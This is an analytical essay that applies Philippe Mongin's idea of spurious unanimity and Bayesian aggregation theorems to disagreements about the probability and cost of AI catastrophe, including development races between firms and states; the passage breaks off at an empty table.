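# Spurious unanimity when people disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe

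## Risk estimates, risk tolerance and the Pareto principle

Welfare economics studies when one policy is better for a society than another. One of its basic rules, the Pareto principle, holds that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, the society should rank them the same way. The rule looks close to self-evident when people know what each option will bring. It is harder to defend when they do not know, because people can then agree on a choice while disagreeing about what will follow from it and about how good or bad that would be. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the phrase "spurious unanimity" for agreement on a choice that rests on conflicting reasons, such as incompatible probabilities combined with different values. Baccelli and Pivato (2020) credit him with coining the phrase in their obituary, *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*.

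Advanced AI is a natural place to look for spurious unanimity. The outcomes people discuss range from human extinction, after an AI system that does not share human goals takes control, to cures for most diseases and enormous wealth. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate how often such a thing goes wrong, so each person has to supply their own probability. Suppose Anna and Ben both say that development should proceed. Anna puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and at 10% she would want development stopped. Ben puts the chance at 40% and thinks the potential benefits justify the risk. If Anna came to believe Ben's estimate, she would oppose him. Does their agreement settle the matter for a society made up of the two of them?

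### Subjective expected utility

The standard account in economics of what goes into each "yes" is subjective expected utility. An act is something a person can do, a state is a way the world might turn out that she can't control, and an outcome is what she ends up with when she performs a given act in a given state. Her probabilities measure how strongly she believes that each state is the actual one, and her utilities measure how good each outcome is by her own standards. The value of an act is the sum of its outcomes' utilities across the states, each weighted by the probability of that state. She chooses the act with the highest value.

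The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order (a dry walk without the umbrella is best and getting wet is worst), but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes therefore matter as well as their order. Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

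Economists speak of "risk" when the situation supplies probabilities that everyone uses, as at a roulette table, and of "uncertainty" when people rely on their own opinions, as at a horse race. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, admit that this usage clashes with ordinary language. The chance of an AI catastrophe is a case of uncertainty in this sense. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that, under uncertainty, anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if she had one definite probability for each event and a utility function that is fixed except for its scale. An observer who knew enough of her preferences could therefore work out both her beliefs and her values.

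### The choice between proceeding and stopping

The simplest version of the AI choice has two acts, proceeding with development or stopping, and two states, one in which development would go well if it proceeded and one in which it would end in catastrophe. Stopping does not change which state is true, but it prevents anyone from finding out. Let a person's doom estimate, p, be the probability she gives to catastrophe if development proceeds. Stopping has value 0, success has value b, and catastrophe has value −L, where b and L are both positive.

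| | Development would go well (probability 1 − p) | Development would end in catastrophe (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | b | −L |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of proceeding is (1 − p)b − pL, and the expected utility of stopping is 0. Proceeding is better when (1 − p)b is greater than pL. Adding pb to both sides turns this into b > p(b + L), and dividing by b + L gives the rule:

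proceed exactly when p < t, where t = b/(b + L).

The number t is her risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe she would accept in order to proceed. At p = t she is indifferent. Because the scale of L and b is arbitrary, t depends only on their ratio. If she thinks catastrophe is as bad as success is good, her tolerance is 50%. If she thinks it is nine times as bad, her tolerance is 10%, and at ninety-nine times it is 1%.

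We can assign success a utility of 1 for both Anna and Ben, and catastrophe a utility of −19 for Anna and −1 for Ben. Anna's risk tolerance is then 1/20, or 5%, and Ben's is 50%. A third person, Carla, has Ben's estimate of the probability of catastrophe and Anna's values, and a fourth, Dev, has Anna's estimate and Ben's values.

| | Doom estimate p | Cost of catastrophe L (with b = 1) | Risk tolerance t | Expected utility of proceeding | Choice |
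|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2% | 19 | 5% | +0.60 | proceed |
| Ben | 40% | 1 | 50% | +0.20 | proceed |
| Carla | 40% | 19 | 5% | −7.00 | stop |
| Dev | 2% | 1 | 50% | +0.96 | proceed |

When someone says "proceed", we learn only that their p is below their t, not the value of either. New evidence can therefore divide people who had agreed to proceed. Suppose research convinces both Anna and Ben that the true figure is 10%. Anna's expected utility from proceeding falls to −1.0, so she now opposes it, while Ben's rises to +0.8, so he favours it more strongly than before.

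At least one serious calculation gives a risk tolerance far higher than Ben's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers whether to launch an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, counting only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means p must be below about 97%. The rule above gives the same answer, because success adds 1,360 years to the 40 that people would have anyway, catastrophe takes away those 40, and 1,360/1,400 is about 97%. A person who valued the choice this way and thought catastrophe 90% likely would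 still say "proceed", and a simple count of votes would group them with someone whose doom estimate was 0.1%.

The 97% threshold is a result about average life expectancy, not a recommendation. It is also sensitive to its inputs. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33%. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, so that the thousandth extra year mattered much less than the first, the original figures of 40 and 1,400 years would give about 83%. Bostrom goes on to consider models with diminishing returns and discounting of the future. He leaves for later work the perspective that counts people who do not yet exist, under which losing the whole human future would weigh heavily in L.

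Bostrom is right that stopping is not safe, even though the model sets its value at 0. By his count, 170,000 people die every day in the world without superintelligence, and he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison. The model allows for this, because b and L measure how much better or worse things would be than if we stopped. It leaves out the option of waiting. If a few years' delay would let safety research lower p, then p < t shows only that proceeding now is better than never proceeding, and a short delay might be better than both. In Bostrom's models the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research makes little progress. The choice between proceeding and stopping is still a useful simplification, because two options are enough to show the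 problem with unanimity.

A second complication is that a person's t reflects her factual beliefs as well as her values, because b depends on what she thinks success would bring. Someone who expects 1,400 years of healthy life and someone who expects 20 extra years may value a year of life identically and still differ in tolerance by more than 60 percentage points because they disagree about medicine. A survey that asks for both p and t therefore cleanly separates factual opinions from values only if respondents agree on what "success" and "catastrophe" consist of.

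### The Pareto principle before and after the uncertainty resolves

The Pareto principle constrains a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who ranks options on behalf of everyone. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, distinguishes a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the planner must prefer it too. Under the strong version, the planner must be indifferent between two options if everyone is, and must prefer one to the other if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

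Anna and Ben both strictly prefer proceeding, so the weak version is enough to commit the planner. If Erik joins them, with a doom estimate and a tolerance of 10% each, he is indifferent. The weak version then no longer applies, but the strong version still commits the planner to proceeding. If Carla, who wants to stop, takes Erik's place, neither version applies. One dissenter is enough to rule out both, and real societies have many. Bostrom's paper is in part a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI development because they regard catastrophe as almost certain. Literal unanimity about AI is more likely in a company board or a small alliance of governments than in a whole country. The principle still matters beyond those groups, because any general method for turning individual opinions into a social choice must also cover unanimous cases.

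Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that whatever citizens decide together should take effect. Anna and Ben may have every right to decide, but the Pareto principle concerns whether a planner judging which option is better must adopt their ranking because they both hold it.

The Pareto principle can apply to people's preferences before or after uncertainty resolves. Under the ex ante version, if everyone prefers one uncertain option to another, given their own beliefs, society should too. The ex post version applies to outcomes state by state, as people would rank them once they knew which state they were in. In the AI choice, Anna and Ben both favour proceeding, so the ex ante principle requires the planner to proceed. The ex post principle requires the planner only to respect their shared ranking of success above stopping and stopping above catastrophe.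 That ranking does not determine the choice, because proceeding is better than stopping in one state and worse in the other, so the planner also needs a probability for each state.

Economists who accept only the ex post version want the planner to form that probability and then maximise expected utility. Mongin objects that they do not explain how the planner should arrive at the number, beyond advising the use of all the relevant information. For Anna and Ben, the decision may depend entirely on that number, since a planner who shared Anna's values would proceed at 2% and stop at 40%.

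Unanimity has far more force when people differ only in their values. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on all the probabilities, including a 3% chance of doom. Both still want to proceed, though Anna by a smaller margin, since 3% is close to her limit of 5%. A planner who refused would have to overrule the values of everyone affected, without being able to cite a factual mistake. Mongin and Pivato describe a classic objection to the ex ante principle, on which a planner must take utilities as given because they are neither correct nor incorrect, but can dispute a probability if she has good evidence. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, likewise find the principle more convincing when beliefs are identical, and also when tastes are identical and only beliefs differ.

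Mongin is less convinced even by the easy case. He argues that a person's taste for reading over gymnastics gives society no reason to fund libraries, even if everybody shares it. He adds that people can prefer things that are bad for them, such as a smoker who would be better off stopping. This is a fair point about tastes in general, but it seems weaker when the stakes are survival and long life, because what people prefer is then unlikely to differ much from what is good for them.

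The best-known formal result about unanimity and uncertain options belongs to this easy case. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and Mongin (1994) counts it among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. Suppose that the planner and every individual rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent whenever all the individuals are. Then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, W = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, plus a constant. Under the full strong Pareto principle, the weights can all be positive. Harsanyi took this as a foundation for utilitarianism, since it derives a sum of utilities from so few assumptions. But the probabilities in his lotteries are given, as in roulette, so everyone, including the planner, uses the same ones.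 As Gilboa and colleagues put it, individuals in this framework can differ in their preferences but not in their beliefs.

When everyone shares the same p, the theorem and the ex ante principle are consistent. The planner's value for proceeding is the weighted sum of each person's (1 − p)b − pL, so if every term is positive, the total is too, and the planner proceeds as everyone prefers. The planner can also get the same answer by first adding up the weighted b's and L's across people and then applying p once. This second method doesn't work when Anna's p is 2% and Ben's is 40%, because there is no single p to apply.

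## What makes a unanimous choice spurious

Mongin argues that unanimous support for proceeding does not by itself give a planner a reason to proceed, even if she has no single probability of catastrophe to apply. He presented the argument in 1997, and *Economics and Philosophy* published it in print, almost unchanged, in 2016. He assumes that each person in his examples has thought the matter through and can defend her preference. The group's agreement is spurious because of how the reasons are distributed among its members, even though each person's own reasons may be good.

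### The argument from reasons

The argument has three premises:

1. The planner must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
2. People's preferences between the options are not, taken by themselves, such a reason.
3. The planner may draw her reasons only from people's preferences and from the reasons they have for those preferences.

Mongin regards the last premise as the individualism built into any version of the Pareto principle. The planner is "non-creative", meaning she adds no values or information of her own.

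The planner needs reasons, and the preferences do not supply any, so she can draw only on the individuals' own reasons. If those reasons agree, she can adopt them. If they conflict, she would have to add a rule of her own to decide between them, so she has no grounds for endorsing what everyone prefers. She has no grounds for opposing it either, because the conflicting reasons don't favour the alternative any more than the unanimous choice. Mongin accepts that she may still end up on the same side as everybody else, but she would then be relying on one camp's reasons rather than on the unanimity.

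Defenders of the Pareto principle will resist the claim that preferences are not reasons, and Mongin himself says that the usual version of the principle depends on denying it. He defends the claim partly by arguing that people may not have considered everything, such as how a new bridge will redirect trade. That is a weak defence in a paper about ideally reflective people. A better one is that a reflective person's preference already follows from her probabilities and values, so a planner who counts it as a further reason counts them twice. Someone who thinks that people have a right to run their own risks will not accept this, since on that view a preference matters because of whose it is.

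The premise that rules out a planner's own information is also unrealistic, since a government can commission research on AI risk and form its own estimate. Relaxing the premise does not justify the Pareto principle, though. A government with its own estimate can decide between Anna and Ben, but it then acts on that estimate and does not need their agreement.

### The bridge

In Mongin's main example, L is a poor country with old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful social life. Its neighbour, T, has grown rich quickly, at the cost of its traditions and its environment. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree. One group in L expects the bridge to bring a flood of goods, people and techniques from T that will sweep away the old way of life within a generation, and they look forward to this. Everyone else in L values the old way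 of life and thinks the country is too small to interest T's businesses. They expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient for the poor without threatening that way of life. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not base its case for funding it on this agreement.

He then restates the example in algebra. Let E be an event, and let c and c′ be two outcomes. Act *a* produces c if E happens and c′ if it does not, and act *b* does the reverse. One person thinks E more likely than not and prefers c to c′. Another thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′ to c. For each of them, the difference between the two expected utilities is

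EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

Both brackets are positive for one person and both are negative for the other, so the product is positive for both and they both choose *a*. Suppose they give E probabilities of 80% and 30%, and each assigns 1 to the preferred outcome and 0 to the other. The person at 80% values *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2, and the person at 30% values them at 0.7 and 0.3. They make the same choice because their disagreement about how likely E is cancels their disagreement about which outcome is better.

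Mongin shows that, within Savage's theory, such cases can be constructed whenever two people have different probabilities, however slightly different, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1%, another gives it 38%, and both accept that a certain die is fair. Consider the event "catastrophe, or the die lands on 1 or 2". The first person gives it a probability of 34% and the second about 59%, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not. If a prize goes to the second person's favourite charity when the event happens and to the first person's when it does not, both will prefer this arrangement to its reverse. Mongin's proof replaces the die with Savage's assumption that one can always divide an event into smaller ones.

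Whether two people's reasons conflict depends on what counts as a reason. Under subjective expected utility, only probabilities and utilities count, and Mongin concedes that a different account might identify reasons the two people share. He suspects that the problem would also arise in other theories that explain choices by beliefs and desires, but he does not try to prove it.

He also thinks unanimity can be spurious when nobody is uncertain about anything. In a variant of the bridge story, everyone knows the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" welcome the destruction and dislike the convenience, because they fear the poor will demand more political power once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" welcome the convenience and regret the destruction. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes,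 so both support the bridge, and Mongin again denies that the planner has to follow them.

This extension is much harder to accept. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* repeats the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to no plan at all. If their agreement doesn't count, neither does the agreement behind most political coalitions. The cynics and the sentimentalists are not mistaken about anything, and neither group could learn anything from the other that would change its mind about the bridge. In the original story, at least one group has the facts wrong, and correcting the error could end the agreement. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ so much that the AI case resembles the original story, so the rest of the discussion concerns spurious unanimity of that kind.

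### Raiffa's panel and the duel

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had described the same problem in his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, as a difficulty for anyone who takes expert advice. A decision-maker consults a panel of experts, each of whom supplies probabilities for the possible scenarios and utilities for the outcomes. As Gilboa and colleagues summarise the example, every expert may prefer one option even though the panel's average probabilities and average utilities favour the other. Raiffa thought the decision-maker should go by the averages.

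In Metschl's numerical version, Alice and Bob must choose between options x and y, and the result depends on which of two states, s₁ and s₂, is true.

| | Probability of s₁ | Probability of s₂ | Utility of x in s₁ / s₂ | Utility of y in s₁ / s₂ | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 / 3 | 1 / 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 / 9 | 9 / 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
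| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but x has the higher average utility in both states, so averaging favours x whatever the probabilities. Alice chooses y because she expects s₂, where y is better for her. In s₁, y would be nine points worse than x by her own values, but she thinks s₁ is unlikely. Bob expects s₁ and gives little weight to s₂, where y would be seven points worse for him. Both choose y only because they assign different probabilities to the two states. Averaging is only one way to combine opinions, but an impossibility theorem shows that other methods have the same problem.

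The best-known illustration comes from Gilboa and colleagues. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, and either can back out. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a gentleman gives himself probability q of winning, the duel is worth q − 5(1 − q), or 6q − 5, to him. He therefore wants to fight only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth at least 0.10 to him.

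The two men's probabilities of winning should add up to 100%, but they add up to at least 170%. Each man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, so no shared belief could make both want to fight. If they agreed that the duel was an even match, each would value it at −2. Gilboa and colleagues say that a disagreement over tastes and a disagreement over beliefs "cancel out" here. They claim only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong. This matches Mongin's conclusion that the planner is free to choose either option.

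Metschl doubts that the duel and the panel are as similar as Gilboa and colleagues suggest. Society can form its own opinion of duelling, but Raiffa's decision-maker relies on the experts for his, so he has less to replace their agreement with if he overrides it. Governments deciding about advanced AI are often in a similar position, because few officials can estimate the probability of catastrophe without relying on the researchers whose verdict they would be overriding.

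### Common stakes: Ana and Ben

The next two examples and their numbers are original illustrations, not taken from the works cited. They replace the earlier Anna and Ben, whose estimates were 2% and 40%, with a similar pair, Ana and Ben, whose figures make it easier to compare beliefs and values. Ana and Ben face a common-stakes gamble, in which everyone gains if it goes well and everyone loses if it goes badly.

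| | Doom estimate p | Value of success b | Cost of catastrophe L | Risk tolerance t | Expected utility of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 1 | 19 | 5% | +0.80 |
| Ben | 38% | 4 | 6 | 40% | +0.20 |

Stopping is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, so both want to proceed. The size of Ben's values, unlike their ratio, matters only when someone adds his utilities to Ana's.

The planner has two estimates and two sets of values in front of her, and she can combine them in four ways.

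| Expected utility of proceeding | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's estimate, 1% | +0.80 | +3.90 |
| Ben's estimate, 38% | −6.60 | +0.20 |

Ana's actual position is at the top left and Ben's is at the bottom right. A planner who thought that Ben was better informed about AI and that Ana's values were closer to the public's would be at the bottom left and would firmly refuse to proceed. Neither Ana nor Ben holds that combination of estimate and values, but each holds one part of it. Averaging their estimates and their values separately, as Raiffa would, also leads to a decision not to proceed.

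Mongin's tentative repair to the Pareto principle provides a test of whether Ana and Ben's agreement is spurious. Under the repaired version, unanimity binds the planner if and only if people agree on both the probability ranking and the utility ranking behind their preferences. Ana and Ben agree on both. Each thinks success is more likely than catastrophe, Ana by 99 to 1 and Ben by 62 to 38. Each ranks success above stopping and stopping above catastrophe. They differ only in the size of the numbers, so by this test their agreement is genuine and the planner must proceed.

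This answer is wrong, and the algebra shows why the test fails. When two acts simply swap outcomes, each person's preference depends only on the signs of the two brackets, which rankings are enough to determine. But proceeding has an uncertain outcome and stopping is fixed at 0, so the choice between them depends on whether p is below t, which rankings cannot determine. Carla, the third person in the simple model, put catastrophe at 40% and thought it nineteen times as bad as success was good. She shares both of Ana and Ben's rankings but wants to stop, so those rankings cannot be the reason Ana and Ben want to proceed. The bridge choice has the same structure as theirs, because not building it leaves L roughly as it is whatever T's businesses would have done. The swapped acts are therefore a simplification of Mongin's own story.

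Elsewhere in the paper he counts people's actual probabilities and utilities among their reasons. By that standard Ana and Ben agree for different reasons, because 1% and 38% cannot both be right. Applied strictly, though, the standard would make nearly every agreement spurious, including one between two people who put the risk at 1% and 1.1%.

Levi's 1990 proposal, which Metschl sets out, falls between the two. Each person keeps her own values and re-evaluates the options using everybody else's probabilities in turn. Her preference is robust if it stays the same under all of them, and Levi would require the planner to follow unanimous preferences only if they are robust in this sense. Ben passes, since Ana's estimate makes proceeding look even better to him. Ana fails, because at Ben's 38% she values proceeding at −6.60. If somebody with an estimate of 3% took Ben's place, Ana would pass,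 since proceeding would still be worth +0.40 to her. The test therefore treats a disagreement about p as harmless unless it would change someone's preference.

Metschl raises the objection that people may see no point in adopting a perspective they are convinced is false. Ana may regard 38% as simply a mistake that has no bearing on what she wants. That seems right for Ana's own decision, but the planner does not know whose estimate is mistaken.

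Ana and Ben's agreement is therefore spurious, but less so than the duellists'. If the two gentlemen swapped beliefs, both would back out, but if Ana and Ben did, only Ana would change her mind. No shared belief could lead both gentlemen to duel, whereas Ana and Ben would both proceed if they shared any estimate below 5%.

Mongin gave up the repaired principle for another reason. People can agree on a probability and all be wrong in a way that the planner can detect. His example is an urn that holds mostly black balls and, say, 10% white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and the planner asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball assumes that the other person probably drew a black one, and so gives "even" a probability of only 10%. If both of them give that answer, the planner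 can infer that both drew white balls, so "even" is certain and it would be a mistake to adopt the probability they agree on.

According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), Mongin and Pivato later named this pattern "complementary ignorance". Two AI companies could fall into it if each dismissed one alarming test result as a fluke without knowing about the other's. The remedy is simple if people are willing to share what they have learned. In the urn example, both people reach the planner's conclusion as soon as they hear each other's answers.

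### Rival stakes: two blocs

In a rival-stakes gamble, one party's good outcome is another's bad one. Suppose two blocs of countries can either race to build superintelligent AI or halt together. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race, with a 10% chance that the rival wins and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, −2 to the rival winning, −5 to catastrophe and 0 to a joint halt. Racing then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 for each bloc, so both prefer racing to a joint halt.

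The two blocs agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe. They disagree about who would win, since each gives itself an 80% chance and they cannot both be right. If the catastrophe risk is 10%, a bloc wants to race only if it thinks its own chance of winning is above about 77%, and two such chances add up to more than the remaining 90%. If both blocs thought they were evenly matched, at 45% each, racing would be worth −0.95 to each. This is the duel with an added risk that both parties die. The blocs also fail Mongin's test on rankings, as they should, because each thinks its own victory is the most likely outcome and ranks the other's victory below a halt.

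Asking the blocs only about doom would not reveal their disagreement. Each bloc puts the probability of doom, p, at 10%. Each also has a risk tolerance, t, of about 12%, because it expects a race without catastrophe to be worth 2/3 on average, and 2/3 divided by 2/3 + 5 is about 0.12. Someone who asked both governments for p and t would get identical answers and might conclude that they agreed on everything important. But t depends on what each bloc expects "success" to bring, and they disagree about that.

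### A race that neither side wants

Two blocs may race because each expects the other to, even though both would rather halt together. They then have no unanimous preference for racing, spurious or otherwise. Mongin illustrates the general point with an election in which every voter chooses candidate X for strategic reasons, although some prefer W and others prefer Z. X wins unanimously, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply to the result because the voters' preferences were not unanimous.

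The trap can arise even when the blocs agree about the facts. Suppose both have the same forecast, in which each side is equally likely to win, and their utilities stay the same. For simplicity, assume that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one bloc races or both do, and that a bloc racing alone wins unless catastrophe occurs.

| Shared estimate of catastrophe | Both race | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races | Both halt |
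|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.95 | +0.40 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.40 | −0.20 | −2.60 | 0 |

In both rows, each bloc prefers a joint halt to a joint race but will race if it expects the other to. At 10%, each would also be tempted to break a joint halt, since racing alone is worth +0.40. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better move whatever the rival does. At 20%, a bloc would halt if it were sure its rival would.

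Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would be of the kind in the lower row, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. They reason that such a powerful technology would give rivals a motive to attack before it was finished, would threaten its builder if the builder lost control, and would concentrate power dangerously at home even if the builder kept control. They conclude that a well-informed state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it believed that others would. The two blocs with 80% confidence differ from these states because each would prefer racing to mutual restraint even if it were certain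 that the other side would comply. Whether real governments are more like Katzke and Futerman's states or the two blocs depends largely on how confident they are of winning.

Economists have found a similar structure in competition between companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and the risk rises. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway.

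Dziuda explains why firms might all take a gamble that each considers bad in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. An outsider who saw every company pressing ahead might conclude that they all thought the gamble was worth it. It would be more accurate to say that each firm thought the gamble was bad but expected the others to take it anyway. In the model, a firm that can credibly commit to going more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off.

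Some company leaders describe their own position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "I would prefer that" but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach. Endorsing a pause that nobody expects to happen is easy, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either man would do. They are still a reason not to treat the companies' conduct as agreement that the risk is worth taking.

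Better monitoring can help firms avoid racing to disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a firm facing a high risk of disaster wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither pushes the technology past a definite threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow. When firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Monitoring would not help the two blocs that each expect to win, because they would still prefer the race even with perfect information about each other's laboratories. They would need evidence about who was likely to win to change their minds.

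## Why no planner can respect every unanimous choice

Raiffa's averages could favor one option when every expert preferred another. Several theorems show that a planner who assigns one probability to each event and one utility to each outcome cannot avoid this unless she copies a member of the society.

The first result came from Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. They looked for a procedure that combines people's probabilities into a group probability, separately combines their utilities into a group utility, and then maximises expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. Under every procedure that meets these conditions, the group adopts one particular person's probabilities, whatever the others think.

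Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) assumes only that the planner's preferences satisfy the Pareto principle and Savage's axioms, which give her some probabilities and some utilities. She does not have to combine people's beliefs and values separately. The paper considers a single society with fixed opinions, so she also does not need a method that would work for other societies. If people's opinions differ enough, the weak version of the Pareto principle forces her to copy one person's preferences, and no planner can satisfy the strong version. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had published a two-person version of the result in 1989.

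Economists call the person whom the planner copies a "dictator". The word means only that the planner's probabilities, utilities or both match that person's, and the person need not have any power.

### A wager on a safety test

An invented example shows why the theorem holds for two people. An AI company is about to safety-test a new model. Ana thinks the model has a 1% chance of failing, Ben thinks it has a 38% chance, and neither cares about the result for its own sake. Ana cares only about the budget of a wildlife charity, Ben cares only about the budget of a hospital, and each values every extra unit of money equally. The planner can make grants to both organizations depend on the result. If the model passes, the charity gains 1 unit and the hospital loses 1. If it fails, the charity loses 10 and the hospital gains 3.

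| | Model passes | Model fails | Expected gain at Ana's 1% | Expected gain at Ben's 38% | Expected gain at the average, 19.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife charity (matters only to Ana) | +1 | −10 | +0.89 | −3.18 | −1.145 |
| Hospital (matters only to Ben) | −1 | +3 | −0.96 | +0.52 | −0.22 |

The scheme is worth +0.89 to Ana and +0.52 to Ben, so both want it. A planner who uses the average estimate expects both the charity and the hospital to lose money, so she rejects the scheme however she weighs Ana's interests against Ben's. This violates even the weak Pareto principle.

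If the planner gives Ana and Ben equal weight, she values the scheme at the average of the four figures in the 1% and 38% columns: (0.89 + 0.52 − 3.18 − 0.96)/4, or about −0.68. To respect their agreement, she would have to count only Ana's stakes at Ana's estimate and Ben's stakes at Ben's. But because she has one probability and one utility function, she also counts Ana's stakes at Ben's estimate and Ben's at Ana's. These two cross terms, −3.18 and −0.96, make the total negative.

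The planner can't avoid this by choosing a different estimate. For any estimate between 1% and 38%, there are stakes that Ana would accept at 1% and Ben would accept at 38% but that the planner would refuse for both. If her estimate is below 1% or above 38%, Ana and Ben would both accept bets on the same side that she expects them to lose.

The planner's remaining options are Ana's and Ben's own estimates. Suppose the planner adopts Ana's 1%, and so values the hospital's part of the scheme at −0.96. If we shrink the charity's stakes to a hundredth of their size, the scheme is still worth +0.0089 to Ana, but the planner rejects it unless Ben has less than a hundredth of Ana's weight. The smaller the charity's stakes, the less weight Ben can have, so a planner who never overrules the pair when they agree must give him none. By the same reasoning, a planner who adopts Ben's 38% must give Ana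 no weight.

The strong version of the principle also rules out copying one person's preferences. Suppose the planner copies Ana's preferences and can give the hospital 1 unit for certain without taking anything from the charity. Ben wants this and Ana doesn't mind, so the strong version requires the planner to prefer it, but a planner who copies Ana is indifferent.

### The general proof

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a short algebraic proof for any number of people. The proof assumes that an option's outcomes can themselves be lotteries with known odds. Uᵢ(f) is the expected utility of option f to person i, using that person's own probabilities pᵢ and utilities uᵢ. W(f), p₀ and u₀ are the planner's expected utility, probabilities and utilities.

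1. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the planner must be indifferent too, so W can depend only on the numbers U₁, …, Uₙ. Tossing a fair coin to decide between two options puts each person's expected utility halfway between its two values, and does the same to the planner's. Only a weighted sum behaves this way for every possible mixture, so W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, plus a constant that we can set to zero. This is Harsanyi's result, except that each U now contains a different person's probabilities.
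2. Consider options that produce the same outcome x in every state. Probabilities make no difference to them, so u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x).
3. Consider options that produce x in one state s, and in all other states an outcome to which everyone assigns utility 0. For these, p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x).
4. Multiply the equation in step 2 by p₀(s) and subtract the equation in step 3. The result is a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + aₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(x) = 0, for every state and every outcome.

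Now suppose each person prefers one of two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between, as Ana does about the charity's budget. Applying step 4 to both outcomes and subtracting cancels everyone else's term and leaves aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] = 0. So each person either has no weight or has the same probabilities as the planner. If no two people have the same probabilities, only one of them can have any weight.

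The version of the Pareto principle determines which weights are possible:

| Pareto requirement | Possible weights | Result if utilities differ as described and no two people share the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|
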